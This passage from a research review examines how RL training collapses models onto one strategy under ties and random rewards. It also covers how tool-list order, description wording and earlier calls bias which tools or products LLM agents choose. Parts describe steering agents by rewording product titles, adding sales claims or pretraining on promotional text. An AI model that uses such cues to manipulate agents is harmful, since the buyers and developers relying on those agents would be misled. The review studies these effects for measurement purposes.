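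### What predicts the winning format

A format's starting share is a poor predictor of whether it wins. Starting accuracy is better for the 150M models, where it predicts the winner in most runs, but it fails for the 1B models. The run in which a format with a 28% starting share beat one with 62% fits the softmax equation in the previous section. If a model has only two formats, the more accurate one always scores above the model's average and the other below it, so training favours the more accurate format however rare it is. The run with eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 contradicts this simple version of the theory.

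One possible reason is that accuracy changes during training, so a format that improves quickly can overtake one that started ahead. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 1B models tend to use prose because a larger model has more capacity to answer correctly in it. The 1B models did end with higher accuracy than the 150M models. But this explanation doesn't fit the run with eight passes, in which the winning format was less accurate at both the start and the end.

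The measure of starting accuracy is also imperfect because it scores each format only on the questions where the model chose it. If a model wrote TinyGSM code mainly for easy questions, TinyGSM would look more accurate than it is. Making the model answer every question in every format would give a fairer comparison.

The results also fit poorly with the theory that training ends at the filtered model, meaning the starting model without its failures. With starting shares of 28% and 62%, filtering would give TinyGSM 90% of the correct solutions in the two formats only if TinyGSM solutions were about 20 times as accurate. (This treats all questions as equally hard.)

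Zhao and colleagues also tried *expert iteration*, which is closer to filtering. A model attempts each problem 64 times, and the researchers keep one copy of each correct solution. They retrain the original model on these solutions, use the retrained model to produce the next set, and repeat. After three rounds, the 150M model that had seen all three collections showed only a slight preference for TinyGSM. This agrees with the theory that filtering roughly preserves the old mix, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Discarding duplicates favours rarer solutions, and expert iteration was less effective than PPO. Starting from a 150M model that had made eight passes over TinyGSM, expert iteration stayed below 45% accuracy, while PPO reached almost 60%.

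A stronger KL penalty preserved some variety. With a coefficient of 0.001, or with no penalty, PPO moved the 150M model almost entirely to TinyGSM. With 0.01, TinyGSM still dominated, but some prose solutions survived and final accuracy was about the same. A tenfold change can matter this much because, under the formula for near-ties, the two-point gap shifts the ratio by a factor of about 7 at 0.01 and about 485 million at 0.001. GRPO switched the same model to TinyGSM even at 0.01. Zhao and colleagues think this happened because their GRPO code put the penalty in the training loss, while their PPO code subtracted it from the reward.

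The closest thing to an exact tie in *Echo Chamber* is between two styles of quotation mark. TinyGSM solutions repeat the question in a comment at the top of the function, and Python accepts either style around it, with no effect on what the function returns. A 150M model that had seen only TinyGSM mixed the two styles before training and settled on one during training. Since the reward didn't depend on the style, something else must have caused the convergence, perhaps that one style happened to appear more often in correct solutions.

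### An exact tie between digit labels

Shenfeld and colleagues designed an image task, ParityMNIST, in which several answers earn exactly the same reward. A small neural network receives an image of a handwritten digit and outputs a digit from 0 to 9. Any digit with the same parity (odd or even) as the one pictured counts as correct. For a picture of a 4, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8.

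They first trained a three-layer network on 500 digit images, choosing each label at random from the five correct ones, and on 500 images of clothing. They then continued training on digits alone and measured how much the network forgot about clothing. The main comparison was between four ways of doing this further training:

- reinforcement learning with GRPO, which rewarded any answer of the right parity
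- supervised training in which every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1
- supervised training in which even digits had the label 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5
- supervised training on the closest labels, which came from the starting network's own probabilities after the removal of wrong-parity answers.

Reinforcement learning reached high accuracy with a smaller KL divergence from the starting network than training on either set of arbitrary labels, and the network forgot less about clothing. Training on the closest labels did even better. Across all the methods, KL divergence on the digit task closely predicted forgetting (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit).

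So reinforcement learning stayed fairly near the starting network but did not find the nearest solution, a weaker result than the convergence theorem in the same paper. This is consistent with the account in which small gradient steps gradually favour the likelier answers, but doesn't confirm it. The same KL divergence could come from one digit becoming more likely than the others or from small random shifts in the probabilities of all five.

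Suppose the starting network gives each of the five correct answers the same probability. Keeping all five then requires no shift in probability among them, while keeping two equally likely answers gives a divergence of 0.92 and keeping only one gives 1.61. The arbitrary labels therefore required a large shift that the task did not need.

The experiment also shows that whoever writes the training examples can decide which of several equally correct answers a network learns. Supervised training copies the answer in the examples, even if four others are just as correct. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a new network on the answers of one that had gone through reinforcement learning, the new network forgot roughly as much as the first. The amount of forgetting depended on which answers the network learned to give, not on the training algorithm.

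They also compared four training methods on science questions with a 3-billion-parameter language model. Two methods used the model's own answers and two used answers from other sources. At similar accuracy, the two that used the model's own answers changed the model less, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers.

### When the reward is a coin toss

A random reward creates a more extreme tie than ParityMNIST does. If a coin toss decides whether an output earns 1 or 0, every output, right or wrong, has the same expected reward. Any systematic change in strategy must come from the model's prior and the training algorithm.

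In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Before training, the model wrote Python in 65% of its solutions on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. It could not run the code, so it predicted the output itself. Training with GRPO and random rewards raised the share of solutions with Python to as much as 95.6%. It also raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for training on correct answers.

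Code and prose solutions were equally likely to earn the random reward, but code solutions were more often correct. Before training, the model's code solutions were correct 60.9% of the time. The paper gives both 28.0% and 35.0% for prose solutions, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%. Using code more often therefore raised accuracy, even though the reward did not measure it. Shao and colleagues also raised accuracy by 15 points without training, by making the model begin every answer with a sentence announcing a Python solution.

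When the model was rewarded for correct answers, its Python use rose at first and then fell as its prose solutions became more accurate. After 150 steps, it used code on 237 of the 500 problems, compared with 410 under random rewards.

The related model Qwen2.5-7B shows more clearly how an informative reward can overturn a habit of writing code. Before training, it used code in 92.2% of its solutions, but those solutions were right 39.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% for solutions in prose. Rewarding correct answers reduced its use of code, and problems on which it switched from code to prose accounted for almost all of its gain in accuracy. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports the same pattern on logic puzzles, where correct rewards reduced Qwen2.5-7B's use of code while random rewards made no significant difference. Llama, a model family from Meta, almost never wrote code on the puzzles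 before or after training, so it had no coding habit to strengthen.

### Does clipping strengthen the habit?

Under a random reward, the average advantage of every strategy is zero, so the softmax equation predicts no steady drift towards code. Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to *clipping*, a feature of GRPO and PPO that limits how much each update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, while a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. They argue that clipping therefore helps outputs that are already likely.

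*Spurious Rewards* tested the idea by disabling clipping in the code and, separately, by changing the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch, which leaves nothing to clip. Over 650 steps, Python use did not rise in either case as it had with clipping. However, runs without clipping varied a lot with the random seed, and some of them also gained accuracy. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, but the 2026 conference version presents clipping bias as the explanation.

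Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They repeated the training on the same model several times and found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

The calculation compares typical sizes in a single update, so it does not show which part has more effect over a full training run. Under random rewards, the unclipped part is mostly noise, which accumulates only with the square root of the number of updates. A correction 17 times smaller that always pushed in the same direction would catch up after about 290 (17²) updates, and a training run can include that many.

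Some of their evidence supports the narrower claim that clipping concentrates a model's choices. During random-reward training, the *entropy* of the model's outputs, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell with clipping and rose without it. But they reject the inference that more concentrated outputs lead to better answers, since a model can also become more confident in wrong ones.

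They also show that noise alone can reduce variety. In a simplified choice between two options, random rewards without clipping lower the expected entropy when the more common option's share is below about 82%, and raise it when the share is higher. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 65% share for code is in the range where noise reduces variety, although noise can push towards either option.

Chen and colleagues propose an alternative explanation for the gains in accuracy, which is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If a model gets n of G attempts right, random rewards reduce the training signal for the correct attempts by an average of n(G − n)/G. For 16 attempts, the loss is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. But correct rewards would have given those attempts exactly that much signal, so on average random rewards remove all of it, however strong the model is. The formula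 can explain why training is steadier for strong models, but not why they improve.

A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with imperfect checks, cites a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of the text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes tests of the same Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised. Correct rewards produced steady improvement on these problems, but random rewards did not. These results cast doubt on whether the accuracy gains show better reasoning. They don't explain away the rise in Python use, though memorised solutions may be one source of the habit.

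The results also differ between models. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards gave little or no benefit to Llama models and to OLMo, a family with open training data. Chen and colleagues found gains in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, and in QwQ-32B, the largest model in any of these experiments. Their results contradict the view that only Qwen's mathematics models benefit. However, accuracy and entropy do not show which solution method training favored. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of the gains as an open question, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

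### Late falls in accuracy

Huang, Xu and Li of Peking University study the effects of long training in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (October 2026). They define strategies by how outputs respond to training, so they don't need a list of known formats.

For each sampled output i, they take the gradient Uᵢ of its log-probability, which gives the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that output more likely. The *coupling* between two outputs is

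K(i, j) = Uᵢ · Uⱼ.

If a small update makes output j more likely, the log-probability of output i changes in proportion to their coupling, K(i, j). If the coupling is positive, output i also becomes more likely. Two outputs are neighbours if their coupling is positive and they have nearly the same couplings with all the other sampled outputs. Outputs with identical sets of neighbours form one strategy. Two photo-renaming scripts with different variable names would probably belong to the same strategy, because training on one would also make the other more likely.

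Huang, Xu and Li checked the definition on correct solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Another language model sorted the solutions by method. Pairs of solutions that used the same method had much stronger couplings than pairs that used different methods, so the groups have some connection with what people would call a method. But the groups also depend on the model and the sample of outputs, so a strategy in this sense isn't a fixed property of a solution.

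Their Theorem 1 says that training concentrates almost all probability on one strategy per question. Let ν be a strategy's share of the probability and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. For small tolerances ζ and δ, there is a step K after which

P(largest ν ≥ 1 − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ,

and this holds until step 1/η. The theorem covers GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO. It assumes:

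- large training and test sets from the same source
- a test accuracy that stays strictly between 0 and 1
- a learning rate that is very small compared with the clipping limit
- outputs whose length L satisfies L ≪ 1/η ≪ L³, where ≪ means "much smaller than".

A learning rate of one millionth and outputs of 1,000 tokens would meet the last condition, since the inverse of the learning rate, one million, is far above 1,000 and far below one billion. K is also far below L in the theorem, so the concentration should happen well before step 1,000 in this example, but the theorem does not determine which strategy wins.

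Huang, Xu and Li trained two Qwen models and one from Microsoft's Phi family using five recipes: GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, and GRPO with either of two penalties for moving away from the starting model. On the 2026 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy under every recipe first rose substantially and later dropped abruptly. With GRPO, for example, Qwen3-4B's reported score was 43.3%, up from 13.3% before training. The researchers also found it increasingly hard to elicit alternative strategies by prompting the models for different methods, which suggests that the models had lost some of those strategies and not merely stopped choosing them.

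To connect the loss of strategies with the drop in accuracy, Huang, Xu and Li prove that nontrivial accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so it does not determine at what accuracy a drop must begin. It also seems possible in principle for a model to keep just one reliable method for each question and still answer every question correctly. The bound does not apply to GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, because many of the questions share the same four possible answers. The researchers treat GPQA as an exception where concentration need not cause a drop.

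A warning signal, which measures how closely the updates from different outputs align, rose before accuracy dropped. This gives some further support to the idea that the loss of variety caused the drop, but unstable training could also make outputs more alike and then less accurate. Stronger evidence is that accuracy stayed stable with Mesh Learning, a method from the same paper that balances the growth of different strategies. Giving models the same descriptions of strategies without the balancing brought little or no benefit.

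These results don't show that the competing strategies were tied. The correct solutions in the coupling test all earned the same reward, but two methods that each produce some correct solutions can still have different success rates. The same paper's theorem on penalties shows that a KL penalty fails to prevent concentration when the best strategy's reward exceeds the second best's by a large enough margin relative to the strength of the penalty. In an exact tie that margin is zero, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a model with a KL penalty to drop either strategy.

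## How do list order and wording decide which tool an agent picks?

After training, a model's weights stay fixed, but the prompt can still change which strategy it uses. In a tool-using agent, the software around the model puts a list of tools into the prompt, with each tool's name, description and required inputs, and the model picks one to call. In tests where several tools or products would do about equally well, both the wording of the descriptions and the order of the list affected which one the model picked.

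### Telling a favourite tool from a favourite position

For *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) built ten groups of five interchangeable tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where companies sell access to services such as weather forecasts and translation. GPT-4 flagged candidates that could not do their group's task, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. For each group, they prepared 100 requests that all five tools could answer.

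A model that repeatedly picks the same tool may be responding to the tool itself or to its position in the list. To separate the two, the researchers gave each model every request five times, rotating the list by one place each time so that every tool appeared in every position once. In each run, the model wrote brief reasoning and then called at most one tool. Each group had 500 runs.

Two scores summarise the choices. Both are total variation distances from an even split:

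tool score = ½ × sum over the five tools of |share of the tool − 0.2|

position score = ½ × sum over the five positions of |share of the position − 0.2|

If a model always calls the same tool, that tool's share is 1 and the others have 0. The favourite's share differs from an even share of 0.2 by 0.8, and each of the other four differs by 0.2, so the tool score is 0.8. The favourite occupies each position equally often, so every position has a share of 0.2 and the position score is 0. A model that always takes the first slot has a tool score of 0 and a position score of 0.8, because the rotation puts each tool in that slot a fifth of the time. With 500 runs, a model that chose at random would still score about 0.04 on each measure.

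| Model or rule | Tool score | Position score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same tool | 0.800 | 0 |
| Always the first slot | 0 | 0.800 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |

GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3 235B have almost the same tool score, but position affects GPT-4.1 mini's choices far more. If a model picked its favourite tool in a fraction a of runs, the first slot in a fraction b, and at random in the rest, its tool score would be 0.8a and its position score 0.8b. GPT-4.1 mini's scores would then correspond to the favourite tool in 41% of runs, the first slot in 53% and a random pick in 6%. Qwen3 235B's would correspond to 41%, 21% and 38%. These percentages only illustrate the scale, because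 other patterns of choice can produce the same scores. A model that split its calls evenly between two tools, for example, would have a tool score of 0.6.

The table also averages over groups that differed considerably. Every model heavily favoured one geocoding tool, while choices among the language-identification tools were more even. Groups with a high tool score mostly had a low position score, and vice versa. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that when no tool stands out, models fall back on position and favour tools near the top of the list.

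They also average the two scores into an overall figure of between 0.25 and 0.38, which they describe as the share of probability that would have to move to make the choice fair. That description fits each score separately but not their average. The average is 0.4 for a model that always calls one tool and also for a model that always takes the first slot, even though shuffling the list would correct the second model's bias but not the first's.

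The tools in a group may be less evenly matched than the design suggests. The benchmark records which tool a model calls but not how well it performs, so two services in a group could differ in speed or reliability. A model might also have learned from its training data that one works better. The scores therefore measure how uneven a model's choices are without establishing that it lacks a good reason to favor one tool.

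Changing the sampling settings made little difference. A higher temperature makes a model's outputs more random, but raising GPT-3.5's from 0 to 2 lowered the overall figure only from 0.350 to 0.285. Rewording the system prompt changed which tools GPT-3.5 favoured in some groups, but it still favoured some tools over others.

### What the descriptions contribute

All the models except GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA tended to favour and neglect the same tools, though these five models came from five different companies. This agreement suggests a shared cause, which could be the prompt text, since every model received the same tool descriptions, or overlapping training data.

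Blankenstein and colleagues first looked for the cause with statistics. For each of the 50 tools they measured seven features:

- how similar the requests were to the description of the service
- how similar they were to the description of the specific function
- the tool's age
- the length of its name and description
- the number of inputs
- how easy the description was to read
- the number of promotional words.

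They then fitted a linear regression for each model to predict the tools' shares. The regressions explained between 14.3% (GPT-4.1 mini) and 38.7% (ToolLLaMA) of the variance.

Even these modest figures overstate how much the features explain. With 50 tools, seven columns of random numbers would explain about 14% of the variance on average, which is what the real features achieved for GPT-4.1 mini. The paper calls the similarity between the request and the function's description the strongest driver of selection. Of the 21 correlations it reports, covering seven features in three models, only two pass the usual 5% significance threshold, and chance would produce about one. Both are for this similarity, at 0.41 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemini. The correlation for GPT-4.1 mini was 0.11.

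Experiments that changed the text provide stronger evidence. The researchers replaced tool names, tool descriptions or input descriptions with random characters, separately and together, and measured how far the choices moved from the original ones in total variation distance. Sampling noise alone would account for roughly 0.05. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling the tool and input descriptions together moved the choices by 0.45 on average. Scrambling names had a smaller and less consistent effect, and scrambling only the input descriptions had the smallest. GPT-3.5 reacted similarly but less strongly.

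Garbling the description of only the most popular tool shifted Gemini's choices by 0.42. This shows that the model uses descriptions, but the options no longer appeared equivalent, since an agent has reason to avoid a tool when it can't tell what the tool does. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular tools is a cleaner test because both remain readable. The swap moved Gemini's choices by 0.34 on average, with large differences between groups. In one group the two tools roughly exchanged their shares. In another almost nothing changed, so something else in the entry must have maintained the preference.

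Scrambling the descriptions and input descriptions of all five tools made Gemini's choices less even. Their distance from an even split rose from 0.365 in the main test to about 0.42, whether or not the names were scrambled too. When the names were scrambled, little distinguished the tools except some technical fields in their input specifications. Good descriptions therefore decide which tool a model favours, but a model can still favour one tool without them.

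To test the role of training data, the researchers continued the pretraining of Qwen3-8B on about 3.5 million tokens of articles, guides and release notes that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification tool. The model chose the tool in 0.6% of runs before this training and 12.2% after a third of it. The remaining two-thirds raised the share only to 12.8%. Exposure alone can therefore create part of a preference, but the model still chose the tool less often than the 20% expected from an even split. The test covered one small model and one unpopular tool, and it doesn't show whether exposure can turn a tool into a favourite.

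Wording has a similar effect on what shopping agents buy. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that shows eight products in two rows of four. They had GPT-4.1 improve the title of one randomly chosen product without inventing features, then compared purchases before and after. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the shopper, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most of the 24 rewrites made no significant difference, but a few made a large one. A desk pad whose new title mentioned "non-slip" and "waterproof" earlier gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 with Claude and an insignificant 2.0 with Gemini. The agents were asked to buy a good product of a given type for somebody with no stated requirements, so any of the eight would have satisfied the request. They were not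 exact ties, however, because they differed in price, brand and rating.

### How much a better position is worth

Allouah and colleagues used the same shop to estimate position effects directly. In 500 scenarios for each of eight product types, they shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings, review counts and badges. They then fitted a *conditional logit* model, which adds up terms for position, price, rating and so on to give each product a utility. The softmax function turns these utilities into probabilities, just as it does with logits. If two products differ only in position, the ratio of their probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their position coefficients.

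The largest coefficient, 2.01, was for the first slot relative to the eighth when Claude Sonnet 4 received the eight products as a text list instead of a web page. A product in the first slot was therefore about 7.5 times (exp(2.01)) as likely to be chosen as an identical product in the last. For eight identical products, the coefficients imply that the first slot would get 30% of purchases and the last 4%, compared with 12.5% each under an even split. GPT-4.1's first slot had a coefficient of 1.08, or a ratio of 2.9. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third slot by a ratio of 2.0, though that estimate is based on fewer trials.

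On the web page, each model preferred the top row but had its own favourite column. The fitted coefficients imply the following shares for eight identical products:

| Model | Most favoured place | Share | Least favoured place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Top row, second column | 27% | Bottom row, first column | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Top row, first column | 37% | Bottom row, third column | 4% |
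| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Top row, third column | 20% | Bottom row, second column | 6% |

Claude Sonnet 4 strongly favours the first entry in a text list, but here it picks the top-left option only about 11% of the time, less than an even share. A seller or tool provider can't count on the first position to help unless they know both the model and the format in which it receives the options.

Position can also outweigh real differences such as price. In the text list, Claude's coefficient for log price was −2.575, so the first slot offset a price about 2.2 times as high (exp(2.01/2.575)). On the web page, moving from the bottom row to the top offset a price increase of 113% for Claude, 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini. The larger figures are somewhat extrapolated, because the experiment mostly varied each price by about a third or less.

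Instructing the models not to be influenced by position left most of the effect in place. Claude's coefficient for the top row went from 1.25 to 1.04, GPT-4.1's from 1.08 to 0.98 and Gemini's from 0.66 to 0.42. Allouah and colleagues call the change for Claude statistically insignificant, but it is more than three standard errors by their own figures, so the instruction probably helped a little.

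A provider's update to a model can change position effects even when the shop stays the same. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, but partway through the study Google replaced it with the final version, which favoured the top row. Blankenstein and colleagues also found that DeepSeek's choices in some groups varied oddly between runs. They traced the variation to an unannounced update and repeated the tests on a single version.

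### Order matters more when little else differs

If order works as a tie-break, its effect should grow as the options become more alike. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models in a way that allows this comparison. An agent read two product pages, open in separate browser tabs, and put one product in the cart. In one version, the products differed somewhat in price and rating. In another, they had the same rating and the researchers altered the pages to make the prices match, but the descriptions still differed, so these were near-ties. Two-thirds of the trials also showed a sales message on one of the pages, and the estimates average over these.

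Viewing order significantly affected only four models when the products had different prices and ratings, but 13 when both were matched. Order hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro when prices and ratings differed. When they matched, the product it viewed first was 47 percentage points less likely to be chosen than the second, which corresponds to choosing the second in about 74% of trials. For GPT-4o, the first product's disadvantage grew from a nonsignificant 10 points to 40.

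Twelve of the 13 models favoured the product they had viewed second. The exception, GPT-4.1 Nano, chose the first product almost every time in every version, regardless of its price or rating.

The study also included 30 people, who made 1,500 choices between the unmatched products. The order effect among them was 4 points, which was not significant. They did not see the matched pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would also rely on order when price and rating don't favor either product.

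Some models that prefer the second product have the opposite preference in lists. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, favours the first entry of a text list but the second of two browser tabs. This may be because an agent that opens pages one after another chooses right after reading the last one, while a list arrives all at once. The experiments do not test this explanation, but they do show that a model's position bias can change with the interface.

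### Identical options, and what an even split can hide

The closest thing to an exact tie in this literature is a control experiment in Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo's *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026). They showed seven language models two product cards with identical contents and asked which product they would recommend. Every model picked the first card in all or nearly all trials. Since each product came first in half of the trials, each model still chose each product half the time.

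Looking only at how often each product wins, one could conclude that the models were indifferent. Buecheler and colleagues warn against exactly this reading. Two very different agents produce the same total:

| Agent | Chooses product A when A is first | Chooses A when A is second | Chooses A overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always takes the first card | 100% | 0% | 50% |

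Alternating the order is good practice because it stops position from favouring one product. But it hides the second agent's rule of choosing by position unless the experimenter reports the results for each order separately. In the terms of *BiasBusters*, this agent has a tool score of 0 and the highest possible position score, which is 0.5 when there are two options. If a real shop or tool list keeps the same order for everyone, as they often do, an agent that looked perfectly balanced in the laboratory would send every customer to the same product.

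The study's overall position effect is much smaller. Across its main set of tests, GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. Most of those trials were not ties. One of the two products usually had an added sales sentence, and in seven-eighths of the trials that product also cost 2% to 26% more than the other. In the conditions where the added sentence had little effect, the first option's share rose to about 65%. The 56.3% figure therefore understates the effect of position in an exact tie.

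To measure how strong the position rule is, the researchers raised the price of the first card until the model chose it only half the time. This took an increase of 1.0% for GPT-4o, 1.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.2% for Llama-3.3-70B. In these models, position behaves like a tie-break, deciding the choice only when the options are otherwise nearly equal. GPT-4o mini needed an increase of 14.0%, and Amazon's Nova Micro and the small Llama-3.1-8B still preferred the first card when it cost 80% more.

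These numbers seem to conflict with the mock shop results, where being in the top row affected the choices of two of the three models about as much as doubling the price. The two experiments used different models, but they also posed different kinds of choice. When two cards match in every detail except the price, the cheaper one is obviously the better buy. The shop's eight products differed in brand, rating and review count, which left much more room for judgement, and a model may never work out which is best. Most real choices between tools are more like the shop than the matched cards, so position may often matter even when the tools aren't exactly tied.

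The same experiments show that one sentence can break a tie. When the researchers added "Each unit has a printed serial number on the housing" to one of two matched products, GPT-4o chose that product in 99% of trials at equal prices, but raising its price by 2% cancelled the effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same product in 42% of trials, and four other models split evenly. When the added sentence instead claimed that more than 10,000 customers had chosen the product, GPT-4o chose it in 100% of trials at equal prices and kept favoring it until it cost about 13% more. The two sentences had nearly the same effect on GPT-4o at equal prices, so only the price test shows that the customer claim had a much stronger influence.

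### How far the results apply to current models

The seven models in *BiasBusters*, the three in the mock shop and the 17 in the browser-tab study all now have successors. The newest general-purpose models in these experiments are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Buecheler and colleagues tested in July 2026, and Anthropic has released newer ones since. The exact scores therefore describe older models, though some of the patterns may still hold for newer ones.

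Larger models are generally less biased. Within the Qwen3 family, the overall bias figure in *BiasBusters* fell as size increased from 1.7 billion to 235 billion parameters. In the matched browser test, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 showed no significant order effect, while GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano favoured the second product by 27 and 44 points. The product descriptions in that test differed from each other, and it may be that more capable models choose based on such differences while smaller ones rely on order.

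But even a more capable model has no reason to prefer one of two identical cards. With identical cards, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose by position just as the older and smaller models did. So did Jev, a model from September 2026 that returns a probability for each option and generates no text. It chose the first of two identical cards in every equal-price trial, so the habit does not depend on writing out an answer. A model could avoid the habit by choosing at random, but a pass-or-fail reward doesn't train it to. Newer models will therefore probably use position less often, because they notice more differences, but still use it in exact ties. The identical-card test would be easy to repeat on them.

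### An early choice carries over to later turns

Most of these experiments stop after one choice, but real agents call tools many times in a conversation. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* (ICML 2026) introduces a benchmark for this situation and finds that an agent is more likely to pick a tool in later turns if it has already used it. The effect persists when other exchanges come in between, and it can lead the agent to call the wrong tool for a new request.

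Repeating an earlier tool choice can be reasonable. If an agent has been giving temperatures from one weather service, staying with that service keeps the figures comparable, and the user may well expect it. When two tools tie, earlier use at least has some connection to the task, unlike list order. But when the agent repeats calls to a wrong tool, the options no longer tie, and the user doesn't get a correct answer. The paper also reports that changing a small fraction of the model's neurons reduced the bias and left valid tool calls intact, which suggests that the bias can be separated from the ability to use tools.

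Repetition also means a score based on single choices can miss most of what a user experiences. Suppose five tools tie, an agent makes its first call at random, and each later call repeats the previous tool 80% of the time and otherwise picks afresh from all five. Over many conversations, every tool gets 20% of the calls, so the tool score is 0. Yet in about 59% of four-call conversations, all four calls go to the same tool, compared with 0.8% if the calls were independent. If list order decides the first call, the tool at the top also gains later calls, even if the software shuffles the list after the first turn.

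## What do agents choose in open-ended coding and computer tasks?

In the tool-picking experiments, the agent chose from a list, but developers rarely provide one. A request such as "add user authentication" leaves the agent to think of the options as well as choose among them. Researchers have studied such requests by counting the choices models and agents make when the prompt names no tool, and have found strong defaults. However, the options in these studies are seldom equally good, so a default can reflect a real advantage as well as a habit.

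### Python and the familiar libraries

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.2-3B. The prompts described a programming task without naming a language.

The short tasks came from six public benchmarks, and each model solved each problem three times. Depending on the model, at least one solution used Python for 90% to 97% of the problems. Many languages can solve puzzles of this size, so they are roughly equally good options here. The main exception was a benchmark with reference solutions in Java, where Python's share fell to between 39% and 78%.

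Twist and colleagues then asked eight models for initial code for five projects, including a low-latency trading platform and a library for parallel processing. Python is a poor fit for these projects because it runs slowly and handles parallel work inefficiently. Each model gave 100 responses per project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 model-project pairs (58%), and JavaScript was the most common in 8. No response used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety. Seven of the eight models usually wrote the trading platform in Python.

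The models also had to list the best languages for each project. Their top recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. They generally ranked Python low or left it out but still wrote in it, so not knowing a better option can't be why they chose it.

The choice may still reflect ability as well as habit. A model might write working Python more reliably than working Rust, so Python could be the better choice for it even if an expert programmer would avoid it. Twist and colleagues counted languages without comparing how well each model's programs worked in each language, so their results can't separate preference from ability. The language options for the projects also aren't equally good for a user who needs speed.

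To test which libraries (packages of ready-made code) models choose, the researchers gave eight models 525 Python tasks and told them to use at least one external library. All eight favoured the same three: NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables and Matplotlib for charts. NumPy appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. This was not necessarily a mistake, because a reference solution is only one way to do a task.

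Twist and colleagues' best evidence that models default to particular libraries comes from open-ended projects, where several libraries would have worked. For a web server, 88% of responses used Flask, released in 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, which was released in 2018 and is growing faster. On the tasks with reference solutions, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. Twist and colleagues interpret this as a lack of diversity, since thousands of Python libraries are in wide use, but the reference solutions used only 34, so a narrow set of tasks could explain the low count.

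### What Claude Code installs when nobody names a tool

A coding agent can act on its choice by installing packages and editing the project. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) studied Anthropic's coding agent in four new projects: a Next.js web application, a Python data service, a browser-only application and a command-line program. Their prompts covered 20 categories of tool, such as databases and payments, with five wordings per category. Typical prompts were "how do i deploy this?" and "i need a database, what should i use". They ran three Claude models through the applicable prompts three times each, resetting the project after every prompt, and collected 2,430 responses.

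Ong and Vikati published the study through their firm, Amplifying, which sells private benchmarks and advice to developer-tool companies. The firm therefore benefits if those companies believe agents decide which products succeed. It has published its prompts, raw responses and analysis code, so others can check the counts.

A separate Claude Code agent read each response and extracted the main tool picked. It found a main tool in 2,073 responses (85%). The researchers checked 50 extractions by hand, and about 85% were accurate. The published confidence intervals don't account for extraction errors, so small gaps between tools are weak evidence of a real difference.

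The 357 responses without a pick are not a random sample either. Requests for feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) had no identifiable pick 41% of the time, while requests for a package manager always had one. In 57% of the responses without a pick, the agent had asked a question or requested permission, so the percentages leave out many cases in which the agent let the user decide.

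Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (July 2026) repeated the prompts with Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful Claude model available to everyone. This run produced 761 picks from 810 responses. The most common answers in six categories were:

| Category | Three Claude models, February | Claude Fable 5, July |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
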